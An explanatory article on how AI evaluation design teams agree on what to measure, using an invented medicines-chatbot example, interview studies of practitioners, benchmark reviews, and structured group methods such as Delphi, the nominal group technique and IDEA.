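# How AI evaluation design teams reach agreement on what to measure

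## What do the designers of an AI evaluation have to agree on?

An AI evaluation is a planned procedure for finding out how an AI system behaves, used to help decide whether to release the system, buy it, restrict it or send it back for more work. It can be a set of exam questions that a computer marks in minutes or a trial with users that lasts for weeks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies, deals mostly with capability evaluations, which test how well a model performs certain tasks. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, use "evaluation" more broadly, for the whole process by which a team judges whether a product that runs on a language model (software that generates text) is fit for its purpose, including the interface and the user's circumstances. On either definition, the designers have to agree beforehand on what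 the procedure will look for and what result will count as good, and they often discover late that they had agreed on a term but not on its meaning.

### One word, two constructs

In an invented example, eight engineers and two pharmacists work for a company that has built a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. They have to design the evaluation that will inform the company's decision on whether to release the chatbot. At the first meeting, everyone agrees that accuracy matters most. Then someone reads out an exchange from the pilot. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asked how much ibuprofen she could take for a sore back. The chatbot gave the usual adult dose and advised her to take it with food. One engineer calls the answer accurate because every statement in it is true. One pharmacist calls it badly inaccurate because ibuprofen raises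 the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, and the patient will now take it. They disagree because the engineer is judging the text and the pharmacist is judging what the patient will do after reading it.

Published evaluations vary in a similar way. Al-Arkee, Falade and Paudyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, found 14 studies of AI tools in this area, of which nine list accuracy among their outcomes and three list safety. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated health answers from language models, and found four meanings of "accuracy": that the answer was factually right (45 studies), that it followed clinical guidelines (12), that credible sources supported it (10), and that it was up to date (4). Some studies combined several of these.

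Researchers also differ on whether an accuracy score should include potential harm to the patient. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of dental advice, uses a five-point accuracy scale that includes completeness, safety and the potential to mislead. *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* uses a three-point scale that covers correctness and coverage, with no separate code for how dangerous a bad recommendation is. The warfarin answer would score near the bottom of the dental scale but might be rated "partially correct" on the other. The choice of what accuracy includes can change the verdict on a product. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, for example, found the chatbots' answers highly accurate but only moderately complete and hard to read.

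### Five decisions

The engineer and the pharmacist disagree about the construct, the property the evaluation should capture. A measurement is the procedure that turns a construct into observable data, such as a test set, a rating task or a field observation. A metric is a measurement that yields a number, so a pharmacist's written opinion of an answer is a measurement but not a metric. A criterion is the level of a measurement that counts as acceptable or unacceptable. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish these four because a practitioner who complains that evaluation "doesn't work" may be missing any one of them, and fixing one may not help with the others.

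The table lists the medicines team's decisions in order. Each row shows what the colleagues still disagree about after everyone has accepted the middle column in the rows above.

| Decision | One member's choice | A colleague's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: what decision does it inform? | Whether to release the chatbot | Which of two language models the chatbot should use |
| Construct | Factual correctness of the answers | Safe use of the medicine by a patient who has read the answer |
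| Measurement | Pharmacists read 200 answers and mark every false statement | A second language model compares each answer with the official leaflet |
| Metric | Share of answers with no false statement | False statements per answer, weighted by severity |
| Criterion | At least 95% | At least 99% |

*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven choices that designers still have to make after they settle the concept and the object of an evaluation: the setting, the type of task, the source of inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the type of metric and the method of scoring. The paper then compares three evaluations of biological threats from AI, by RAND, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three relied on human experts for scoring. RAND and OpenAI compared people who had only the internet with people who also had an AI system.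 Google DeepMind's evaluators wrote single prompts and measured how often the model produced problematic output. The three evaluations address roughly the same concern, but results from the two designs aren't interchangeable, because only the comparison of groups indicates what the AI adds to having the internet alone.

A team can also agree on a metric without having a criterion for judging the scores. A researcher working on case management software told van der Maden and colleagues that her team had settled on "groundedness", meaning that an answer is based on the documents the customer supplied. When she asked what the team would do with a score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

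People define the vocabulary of evaluation in different ways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses "evaluation criteria" for the aspects of an output that make it good, such as fluency or correctness. Those are closer to constructs than to thresholds, so two people who have "agreed on the criteria" may have agreed on different things.

### From a concept to a score

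The table lists "factual correctness" without defining it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from a loose idea like this to a test, and propose a four-level framework to slow them down. They adapted it from one that Adcock and Collier published for the social sciences in 2001. The 2025 paper's main example is the extent to which a language model's outputs demean social groups.

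The top level is the background concept, which covers everything that anyone might understand by demeaning text, about any group. Background concepts are broad partly because people want them for different purposes. *The Benchmark Trap* gives the example of a model's mathematical abilities, which software engineers may want to know about because an application needs correct results, while cognitive scientists want to compare the model with human thinking.

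Systematization narrows the background concept to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to things people can observe. Wallach and colleagues choose three groups for illustration (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and draw on the research literature for demeaning linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern p becomes an indicator, a variable c(p) that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output. The definition must also specify how to combine the counts. In this example, the extent of demeaning text in the output is the sum of c(p) over all patterns, so an output with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison scores 3. This sum gives every pattern the same weight, a choice that somebody could object to.

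The team still has to decide who or what will do the counting, which is part of designing the measurement instruments. It might recruit sociolinguists, members of the three groups or crowdworkers, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators and run pilots. It might train a classifier instead. When the team applies the instruments to a sample of outputs, it gets the measurements, such as a 3 for one output and a 0 for the next. (Wallach and colleagues use "measurements" only for these values, while van der Maden and colleagues use it for the procedure.) Whether 3 is too many depends on the criterion, which lies outside the four levels.

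Wallach and colleagues add a process of interrogation, in which people test whether the instruments and their results are valid. Separating the levels helps here. Someone with a disability might point out that the list of patterns omits a familiar one, calling disabled people "inspirational". She needs no programming to raise this conceptual objection. An auditor might find a bug that drops one indicator from the sum, an operational fault that few people outside the technical staff could spot. If the definition exists only inside a scoring script, most people who could contribute to the conceptual debate, such as the pharmacists on the medicines team, can't take part.

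Writing the definition down is hard even for specialists. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a definition can fail. It can leave its scope unsettled, or it can be so specific that it includes the wrong cases and excludes the right ones. The researchers compared three structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric, two from AI tools and one they translated from published research. A domain expert gave all three the lowest mark for clarity, 1 out of 5. The marks are weak evidence about the three methods, because they came from one expert and the published definition was not originally in the structured format. But they suggest that a team should expect its first written definition to be poor.

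### Meanings, facts, values and interests

If the ten people still disagree after an hour, they may be using the same word to mean different things, or they may disagree about the facts, hold different values, or have different interests in the outcome. Real disagreements usually combine these, but the distinction matters because discussion serves a different purpose in each case.

Disagreements caused by different meanings are the easiest to deal with, and discussion can remove them. The case management researcher held what she called a disambiguation session, where she realised that the designers and product managers had been discussing user experience while she and the AI engineers had been discussing something else. Once the medicines team notices that it has two constructs, it can name them separately, for example "factual correctness" and "safe use", and stop arguing over whether the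 warfarin answer was "accurate". The members may still disagree about which construct to measure, but not because they are using the same word differently.

Suppose the engineer now says that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because patients who receive correct answers will mostly act on them correctly. The pharmacist doubts it. This is a factual question, so discussion can settle it only if someone on the team has the evidence. Otherwise, the team can only agree on what evidence would change their minds. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran the right kind of study. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios, some with the help of a language model and some with whatever sources they would normally use. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the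 same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the scenarios concerned symptoms, not medicines, so the team can't infer the size of the gap for its own chatbot. But the result makes the pharmacist's doubt reasonable, and the team could test it in a trial with volunteers.

Suppose the team runs the trial and everyone accepts the finding that one answer in 500 leads a patient to do something dangerous. The engineer thinks this is tolerable, given how many patients have nobody to ask at night, but the pharmacist disagrees. More data will not settle the dispute, because they already agree on the data. Van der Maden and colleagues observe that any threshold embeds values. So does the choice of what to study, and Wallach and colleagues concede that by choosing three social groups they give lower priority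 to all the others. Discussion exposes a conflict of values, and it may change the mind of someone who hears a consideration for the first time, but a team cannot count on that. If discussion fails, they have to vote, compromise or pass the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

Interests are what people stand to gain or lose from the result. The engineers' bonuses might depend on a spring launch, while the pharmacists might fear for their professional registration if a patient comes to harm. A researcher who works on legal document analysis told van der Maden and colleagues that his employer cared most about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), while the vendor, the users and the technical staff each probably cared about something else. A designer of voice systems for vehicles said that early in a project, evaluations with users mattered only so far as they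 helped the project compete for money inside the company. If people admit to such interests, the team can discuss them, but the engineers' bonuses would still depend on the launch date. Interests are also easy to mistake for the other kinds of disagreement. An engineer who wants to launch has a reason to favour the definition of accuracy that the chatbot already satisfies, and may not realise it.

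### Agreement in the team, in the field and between raters

Even if the ten agree, their agreement binds nobody else, and the wider field is far from sharing definitions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare language models. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, with many possible definitions or no clear one. Many teams had therefore settled on a definition for themselves, while teams elsewhere had chosen a different one or none at all.

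NIST, the US standards institute, acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Its draft guidance asks evaluators to define clear objectives, but researchers at Princeton replied that accuracy is not enough and that reliability should count equally. A separate NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. The medicines team may only need to agree among themselves to make their release decision, provided that their definition suits the patients who will use the chatbot. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) discusses this concern under the name "context specification". A hospital that wants to compare five companies'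 chatbots needs all five companies to agree on a definition.

Agreement between raters is something else again. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes construct validity, which concerns whether an instrument captures what it should, from inter-rater reliability, which concerns how consistently people score with it. A common measure of reliability is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

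A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In *Assessing the Quality of AI Responses to Patient Concerns About Axial Spondyloarthritis*, a study of chatbot advice on an inflammatory disease of the spine, the raters who scored accuracy reached an excellent kappa of 0.947. But their accuracy score included a category for bias, which another team might well leave out, and kappa can't show which team is right. Two raters who check only for false statements could agree perfectly that the warfarin answer is fine.

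Low agreement is more informative, though it has several possible causes. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had two reviewers code the same 46 papers and obtained a mean of 0.524 on a variant of kappa, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Careless or badly trained raters can produce a figure like that, and so can designers who never resolved their own disagreements. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, which rely on high-level definitions of a stereotype and on crowdworkers. The definitions do not settle whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so each crowdworker had to decide.

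## How do evaluation teams settle what to measure in practice?

Teams mostly either talk until someone proposes a construct the others can accept or adopt an existing metric. The evidence comes largely from four studies in which researchers interviewed people who build or test language technology, and two of these also included a survey. None of the researchers sat in on the meetings, so they learned only what participants remembered and were willing to say.

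### Working it out in conversation

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 and identified ten evaluation practices. The group included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and two marketing people, from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies, and most of them built on models that another company had trained. Four of the practices are ways of running an evaluation: informal trials ("vibe checks"), user feedback, expert review and automated tests. Three concern evaluation design: identifying the constructs to measure, choosing metrics and turning one-off methods into reusable tools. The other three are organisational: aligning colleagues, documenting decisions and arguing for evaluation to happen at all.

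Thirteen of the 19 described alignment work, meaning sessions or workshops in which colleagues bring out their different views and negotiate shared constructs. The case management researcher's disambiguation session is the fullest example. Her team settled on groundedness because the product managers could understand it and it was the construct her colleagues "were rejecting the least". She didn't claim that it captured quality best. Her colleagues had told her that relevance was too hard to measure. The medicines team could easily choose factual correctness over safe use for a similar reason, because it is simpler to explain to a manager.

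Someone has to put a construct into words before colleagues can negotiate it, and 14 participants described doing this from rough impressions. A researcher on an educational platform noted what he liked and disliked in the outputs, asked himself why, and turned the answers into a list of quality markers. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and entered marks in a huge spreadsheet. Both made their own taste explicit, which is useful before a meeting because colleagues can object to a written marker more easily than to a feeling. However, those colleagues might have written quite different lists themselves.

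It also matters who takes part in the evaluation. A researcher who works on voice interfaces for cars described sessions in which people think aloud as they use the system. Sometimes the model does something only roughly related to the request, and the technical staff see a bug while the user is delighted because the system did what he wanted. A team of engineers would all have agreed on a verdict that was wrong from that user's point of view.

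*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), a study of risk mitigation in generative models, describes how one team chose its evaluation criteria. Three researchers in human-computer interaction, two project executives and two software developers met online for 60 minutes with a facilitator. They split into breakout rooms, and each group took one persona, an invented but typical end user, developer or project leader. The groups shared their questions, and the team then defined metrics to answer them. The format takes so little time that almost any company could copy it. But none of the seven attended as an end user, so someone had to guess what end users would care about. The study also did not compare this team with one that chose its criteria another way.

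### When teams skip the conversation

Van der Maden and colleagues warn that team members who don't align may measure different things without realising it, and end up with results that nobody can act on. The warning is plausible, but it is an inference from individual testimony, because the researchers did not compare teams that held alignment sessions with teams that didn't. The case management researcher said that earlier evaluations had not been systematic and so had no influence on the design. A data scientist at a large company said that when evaluators report a problem late in development without a solution, their colleagues launch anyway and promise to deal with it later, but then nobody invests in the repair.

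Of the 19 participants, 17 had difficulty turning evaluation results into improvements, which the researchers call the "results-actionability gap". That includes at least 11 of the 13 who described alignment work, so alignment sessions, as these practitioners held them, were not enough to prevent the gap.

Part of the reason is technical. A chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, the model, its settings and the documents it retrieves, and a low score doesn't show which of these to change. One small team showed its training chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted this but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the length of the answers or the whole flow of the conversation, and a better meeting beforehand would not have helped much.

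Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that for each component of a product, a team should write down the most likely failure, how it would detect that failure, and what it could adjust in response. This advice might have helped the groundedness team, which had a metric but no plan for a bad score. They base it on what their more successful participants did and on related work, not on a trial.

### Starting from the metric

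Some teams choose a metric without first agreeing on what they want to measure. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who worked on natural language generation (software that produces text) and surveyed 61. Asked about the most important qualities of a system, some interviewees named a metric. One said his team had to make a good text generator, so they checked that its perplexity matched the best published figure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, so lower is better, but a model with low perplexity can still give terrible advice to a patient taking warfarin.

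Interviewees also conflated different constructs. One had learned from linguists that fluency and grammaticality are distinct, and said that most people in his field don't know this. If a team equates fluency with grammaticality and defines grammaticality by the rules of mainstream US English, it will unfairly give low marks to fluent text in Appalachian English or African American Language.

A team that can't decide between metrics may use all of them, which Zhou and colleagues call the "kitchen sink" approach. In the survey, 54% agreed that it is good practice to evaluate with as many automatic metrics as possible, and 57% said they always or often used metrics developed for a different task. Including every member's preferred metric avoids disagreement for a while, but once two metrics rank the same two systems in opposite orders, the team has to choose between them.

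Van der Maden and colleagues found a different response among their participants, who tended to pick a few metrics that they could act on or explain. A data scientist in content moderation chose the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that deserved it) with recall R (the share of deserving items that the system flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

She wanted one number that colleagues could understand even if they didn't know what an F1 score was. But one number doesn't show which kind of error a system tends to make. A moderation system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72, and so does a system with the two figures swapped. The first misses a lot of harmful posts, and the second takes down a lot of innocent ones. Colleagues who have agreed to use F1 may never have discussed which of these errors is worse.

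Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied teams at Microsoft that were adding language models to its products. They interviewed 26 people and then emailed a survey to 12,878, of whom 332 replied and 182 went on to the questions about language models. Of those who rated the statements, 46.5% reported that the choice of metrics tends to be ad hoc, and 31.2% that many teams rely on well-known metrics without considering whether they fit the use. One interviewee said that the hardest thing had been to answer the question "What is a bug?", which had caused many arguments. Another complained that engineers treat an evaluation like an ordinary software test, which every case has to pass, whereas people with research training see 63 failures as information about the system's limits. They had the same results and no shared criterion. (The survey's most quoted figure,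 76.6%, is the share of respondents who reported manual effort in testing. Van der Maden and colleagues cite it as the share of effort that goes into manual testing, which is a different and more dramatic claim.)

The Microsoft teams had begun to deal with this by treating the choice of metrics as research. They brainstormed about what quality meant for their product, consulted linguists and other experts, and revised the metrics several times. One manager described a data scientist who drafted metrics, explained them to the product manager and developers, and asked for feedback. In the survey, 57% had tried something similar and only 2% had not found it useful. That is encouraging, but people can be satisfied with a metric that measures the wrong thing, and Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously evaluate how well any of the practices work.

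### Data, deadlines, money and rank

A team with no procedure for choosing what to measure often chooses whatever the available data can measure. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 59% of respondents ranked relevant datasets among the three resources that most limited their evaluations, and 59% always or often reused datasets from other tasks. If the medicines team starts by looking for a dataset to download, it will quickly find pharmacy exam questions, but probably no collection of conversations with patients who take warfarin and have a sore back. It will then measure factual correctness instead of what the pharmacist wanted to measure, without having discussed the choice.

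Microsoft's teams had a related problem with live products. Privacy rules prevent developers from reading commercial customers' conversations, so they track whether customers notice a feature, try it and keep the output. These figures are available for every product, but they measure use, which is only loosely related to the quality of the text. One interviewee doubted that any available signal could show that the product was generating good content.

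In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, academics and other practitioners reported different pressures. Each group had about 30 respondents, so one person accounts for roughly three percentage points, but some of the differences are far larger.

| Survey response | Academic | Non-academic |
|---|---|---|
| One goal of the evaluation is to report results in a paper | 90% | 63% |
| One goal is to report to their own team or manager | 19% | 53% |
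| Existing standards and practices are among the top three considerations | 67% | 43% |
| Performance in deployed settings is among the top three considerations | 12% | 46% |
| Relevant datasets are among the top three constraints | 48% | 70% |

Reviewers of academic papers may distrust an unfamiliar benchmark, which gives authors a reason to measure what others have measured. One interviewee said reviewers had asked how many benchmarks his team had run but were not concerned about whether the model was more or less biased.

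Companies have a reason to measure what customers like. Interviewees with deployed products talked about clicks and accepted suggestions, and one admitted that his user feedback came disproportionately from enterprise customers. Businesses can legitimately want engagement, but measuring it can favor unsafe answers, since the warfarin patient, for example, would quite possibly have given the ibuprofen answer a thumbs-up.

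The evidence on deadlines is thinner, and nobody has compared rushed teams with unhurried ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that tight schedules discourage industry teams from using slower methods, such as design workshops with users, and one of their interviewees said that product teams don't get enough time to research measures of fairness. Nahar and colleagues report that some teams put off automating their tests to move quickly and later regretted it.

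None of the four studies measured whether the most senior person's preferred construct wins. The closest evidence is two researchers' remarks about their own work. The case management researcher described hers as "95% communication" and said that the people who communicate well win in the end. A researcher who works on filtering media content tries to be in the room when colleagues first conceive a product, because otherwise safety gets added at the end. Both remarks suggest that whether a team adopts a construct depends partly on who argues for it and when, but neither is about rank.

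Interviews are a poor way to find out how rank affects what teams measure. Few people will tell a researcher that they stopped measuring relevance because a vice-president disapproved. They may not even know it, if they remember only a general feeling that relevance was too hard to measure. Self-reports probably also make the process look more deliberate than it was, since a workshop is easier to recall than a default that everyone drifted into, and mentioning it reflects better on the team. Experiments on ordinary meetings can test the influence of status more directly.

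The samples are also biased. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks and conferences, and say they may have missed teams that gave up on formal evaluation. Most of the people Zhou and colleagues reached do research, work on English and live in the Global North. The Microsoft survey had a response rate below 3%, partly because the researchers wrote to everyone who had contributed to a code repository that used a language model, whether or not they had worked on that part. The survey is more useful for identifying common problems than for estimating how common each one is.

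### Public benchmarks and private tests

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks for others to use. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry at the time and one in academia, and some had experience of both. The questions were mainly about how benchmarks are used and kept up to date, so the answers include only a little about how developers choose what to test. Any contrast between industry and academia is anecdotal because the sample included only one academic.

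One academic building a benchmark on mental health found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He held training sessions where the expert annotators discussed cases as a group and everyone could voice an opinion, then had them annotate in several rounds. He regarded disagreement as an obstacle to a usable benchmark, but a developer in industry saw it as part of what she was measuring. She argued that people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, so a good benchmark should cover the range of views rather than enforce one of them.

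Which of them is right depends on whether the annotators read the definition of harm differently or hold different values. If their values differ, more training may only teach them to give the expected answer, and the benchmark would then show high agreement on an unsettled question.

The industry participants relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback for their own safety evaluations, rather than published benchmarks, and they kept changing the tests as new problems appeared. These evaluations informed real decisions, but published benchmarks often seemed not to. One developer said that companies produce benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign" and that a bad score has no definite consequences. Another had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether anyone had adopted it. Only one of the five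 regularly updated his benchmark.

If this pattern holds beyond five people, public definitions of safety constructs come partly from developers who rarely hear how deployed products behave, and the definitions that guide decisions stay inside companies. Outsiders then can't tell whether a company chose a construct because it mattered to users or because its product already did well on it. Li and colleagues ask companies to publish at least a high-level description of how they evaluate safety.

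### What ends up in the benchmarks

Finished benchmarks provide evidence that doesn't rely on people's recollections. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks found that definitions were missing or contested in a large share, and that only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Many developers used existing material, with 42.6% reusing data from earlier benchmarks and 12.3% taking all their test items from readily accessible datasets. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

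The reviewers give the example of a maths exam that students sit without calculators. The exam writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the questions can't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, which have often been difficult for language models. The developers may have wanted to measure mathematical reasoning, but they have measured it only on problems with easy arithmetic.

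Vague constructs also make scores hard to interpret. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the measured property combined several abilities. GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, is a relatively good case because its developers defined what they were testing and attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. But a single score can't show which of the two a model lacks. Bean and colleagues recommend assessing the impact of each skill and warn against generalising from maths results to logical reasoning as a whole.

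The percentages don't prove that poor definitions cause the other faults. A team can define a construct carefully and still sample its questions badly because it can't afford new ones. A case like the maths exam does show a connection, though, because nobody can say that the test has left out large numbers unless the developers have written down whether they belong to the construct. The review covers papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, so it excludes the private tests that the industry developers said they relied on.

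## How do structured group methods work?

A structured method sets who answers which question, in what order, and who sees the answers. The Delphi method, the nominal group technique, the IDEA protocol and decision conferencing combine much the same components in different ways. All four are meant to reduce the advantage that persuasive speakers have in an ordinary meeting, and their success in experiments has varied.

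### What the methods have in common

Suppose the medicines team's most senior engineer opens the meeting by saying that the team should obviously measure factual correctness. Everyone else then starts from her answer. Some will adjust it slightly, a shy colleague will keep a half-formed idea to himself, and someone who disagrees may decide it isn't worth an argument. If all ten team members write down an answer before anyone speaks, each starts from their own.

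People also judge an idea partly by who proposed it, and some methods address this with anonymity. Delphi panels hide names throughout, and IDEA removes them from the charts of estimates that the group discusses. In a nominal group, everyone hears who proposes what, and only the votes are private. Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team, though. If only two of a team's ten members are pharmacists, the others can guess who wrote a comment about bleeding risk.

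Members still need to learn from each other, but open discussion also leads to irritation and deference. Delphi and IDEA therefore use controlled feedback, in which a facilitator collects the answers and returns a summary, which might include the spread of ratings and the reasons for the highest and lowest. The nominal group technique instead gives members equal turns. The facilitator goes round the table taking one idea from each person, so a talkative member can't present several ideas before a quiet one has presented any.

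After the feedback or discussion, members judge again in private. Some may be embarrassed to drop an answer they have defended in front of colleagues, and others may have agreed with the group without being convinced. Judging in private makes it easier for both to give the answer they believe.

These methods need a facilitator who runs the procedure without offering opinions on the subject. A product manager who chairs her own team's session can easily give more time to the ideas she likes without noticing. An outsider is less likely to do that, but may not know enough about medicines to tell two similar ideas apart.

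### The Delphi method

In 1944 the US general Henry Arnold ordered a report on the technology the military might use in future. Formal models and extrapolated trends did poorly on such questions, so at the beginning of the Cold War Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher of the research organisation RAND developed a way of questioning experts instead, called the Delphi method. The experts estimated the probability, frequency and intensity of enemy attacks, other experts commented anonymously, and the cycle repeated until they reached a consensus. The method is named after the Greek oracle, and its inventors disliked the name because it suggested the occult. Many users now want agreement more than forecasts, and medical researchers often use the method to write clinical guidelines.

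The organisers start with a question, a panel and a rule for when to stop. The medicines team might recruit 30 people who will never meet, such as hospital pharmacists, family doctors and patients who take several drugs. In the first round, the panel members fill in a questionnaire with an open question about what could go wrong when a patient acts on the chatbot's answer. The facilitator removes duplicates and turns the replies into perhaps 40 statements. In the second round, the members rate each statement for importance from 1 to 9 and give their reasons. In the third, each member receives their own ratings, the spread of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons, and can keep or change each rating.

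The organisers stop after a set number of rounds, when the ratings settle, or when agreement reaches a threshold they should have chosen beforehand. They then have a list of rated statements, the arguments for and against each, and a record of where the panel remains divided. That record could matter more to the medicines team than the agreement, since it shows where patients and pharmacists see the risks differently.

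A conventional Delphi study takes several months and sometimes years. A fast-track version developed for public health crises can produce results within three weeks. The panel can be much larger than a group that meets, because members don't have to be in the same place at the same time. One technology forecasting project uses 100 experts. Some online versions drop the rounds and let members revise their answers at any time while watching the panel's ratings change. This saves time, but if members see the ratings before giving their own, they no longer form their first answers independently.

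Poorly designed questionnaires produce less useful ratings. If an item asks how important it is that the chatbot avoids dangerous advice, nearly everyone will choose 9, and that consensus won't help the organisers decide what to measure. Ratings of an item such as "answers should be accurate and safe" are hard to interpret, because a 5 might come from someone who cares a lot about one half and little about the other. Organisers who skip the open first round and write all the items themselves may leave out the main risk.

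The facilitator also decides which comments are irrelevant and how to summarise the rest, which gives her a lot of influence over a panel whose members can communicate only through her. If the members are misinformed, the process may only make them more confident in their mistake.

A group can appear to reach agreement because dissenting members drop out. Suppose five members rate an item 9, 9, 8, 3 and 2, a mean of 6.2. If the two who gave the low ratings are tired of being outvoted and don't return the next questionnaire, the mean rises to 8.7 and the remaining ratings are close together, although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who stayed with those of the members who left.

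### The nominal group technique

Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published the nominal group technique in 1971 as a way for groups to identify problems and plan programmes. It is called "nominal" because for part of the session the members sit together but work alone, so they are a group in name only. A session needs one clear question, a facilitator, paper and a flip chart. Members write silently for about 10 minutes, share their ideas for 15 to 30, and discuss them for 30 to 45. With an introduction and a vote, the session takes about an hour and a half. Groups of many sizes can use the method, and ten people is manageable, but taking turns gets slow in a large group.

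The medicines team's facilitator, borrowed from another department, hands out sheets with the question "What should we find out about the chatbot's answers before we decide whether to release it?" Everyone writes in silence. Then each person reads out one idea at a time, and the facilitator writes it on the flip chart in the speaker's own words. Nobody may debate the ideas yet, but people can add new ones that occur to them as they listen.

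Suppose the chart has 19 entries, including "no wrong doses", "matches the official leaflet", "doesn't get anyone hurt", "tells people when to ring a pharmacist", "my mother could follow it" and "same answer if you ask twice". In the discussion, members ask each other what the entries mean and combine the ones that belong together, without deleting any. They put "no wrong doses" and "matches the official leaflet" under factual correctness. The pharmacist tells the story of the patient on warfarin to explain why "doesn't get anyone hurt" doesn't belong there. This leaves five constructs, which each member privately ranks from 1 (most important) to 5.

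| Construct | Ranks on the ten ballots | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe use | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 17 |
| Factual correctness | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 2 | 25 |
| Referral to a professional when needed | 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 32 |
| Clarity | 5, 5, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 34 |
| Consistency | 4, 3, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 5 | 42 |

The ballots appear in the same order in every row, so the first member ranked factual correctness first, safe use second, referral third, consistency fourth and clarity fifth. The item with the lowest sum ranks first. The facilitator can check her arithmetic by making sure the sums add up to 150, because each of the ten ballots contributes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15.

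Safe use comes first with a rank sum of 17, but the result depends on the voting method. Factual correctness has five first places and safe use has four, so factual correctness would have won if each person had voted only for their favourite. A vote between just these two constructs would have tied five to five. Safe use wins on rank sums because most of the people who prefer factual correctness rank safe use second, while four of the five who prefer safe use rank factual correctness fourth or fifth.

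Tactical voting can also distort this scoring. If the first five voters had all moved safe use to last place, its sum would have risen to 31 and factual correctness would have won with 25. A team that suspects tactical voting can look at the ballots before accepting the totals. Either way, it should treat the ranking as a reason to discuss the top two further.

A facilitator can do more damage by merging ideas that are distinct. Suppose she had combined factual correctness and safe use under "accuracy" to save time. If each member ranked the merged item as highly as whichever half they preferred, it would have come first on nine of the ten ballots and second on the other, for a sum of 11, where the lowest possible is 10. The team would have thought it was almost unanimous, without noticing that its members disagreed about warfarin. Recording each idea in the speaker's words helps to prevent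 this, as does asking the people who proposed two ideas whether they mean the same thing.

The technique handles only one question at a time. If the engineers have listed what they can test by Friday and the pharmacists have listed what could injure a patient, ranking the combined list makes little sense. In 1984, Jean Bartunek and Keith Murnighan suggested a modification in which the facilitator asks whether the ideas address the same problem and, if not, sorts them into clusters and runs the procedure on each. Equal turns also don't correct for an unbalanced choice of participants. If eight engineers and two pharmacists each get one ballot, the engineers hold most of the votes and patients have none.

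### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, describe it as a modified Delphi procedure. Unlike in a classic Delphi panel, the experts discuss their answers, and the organisers then average the final estimates instead of waiting for agreement. The method suits disputes about facts that the team can't yet test in a trial, such as how often patients will act dangerously on the chatbot's answers.

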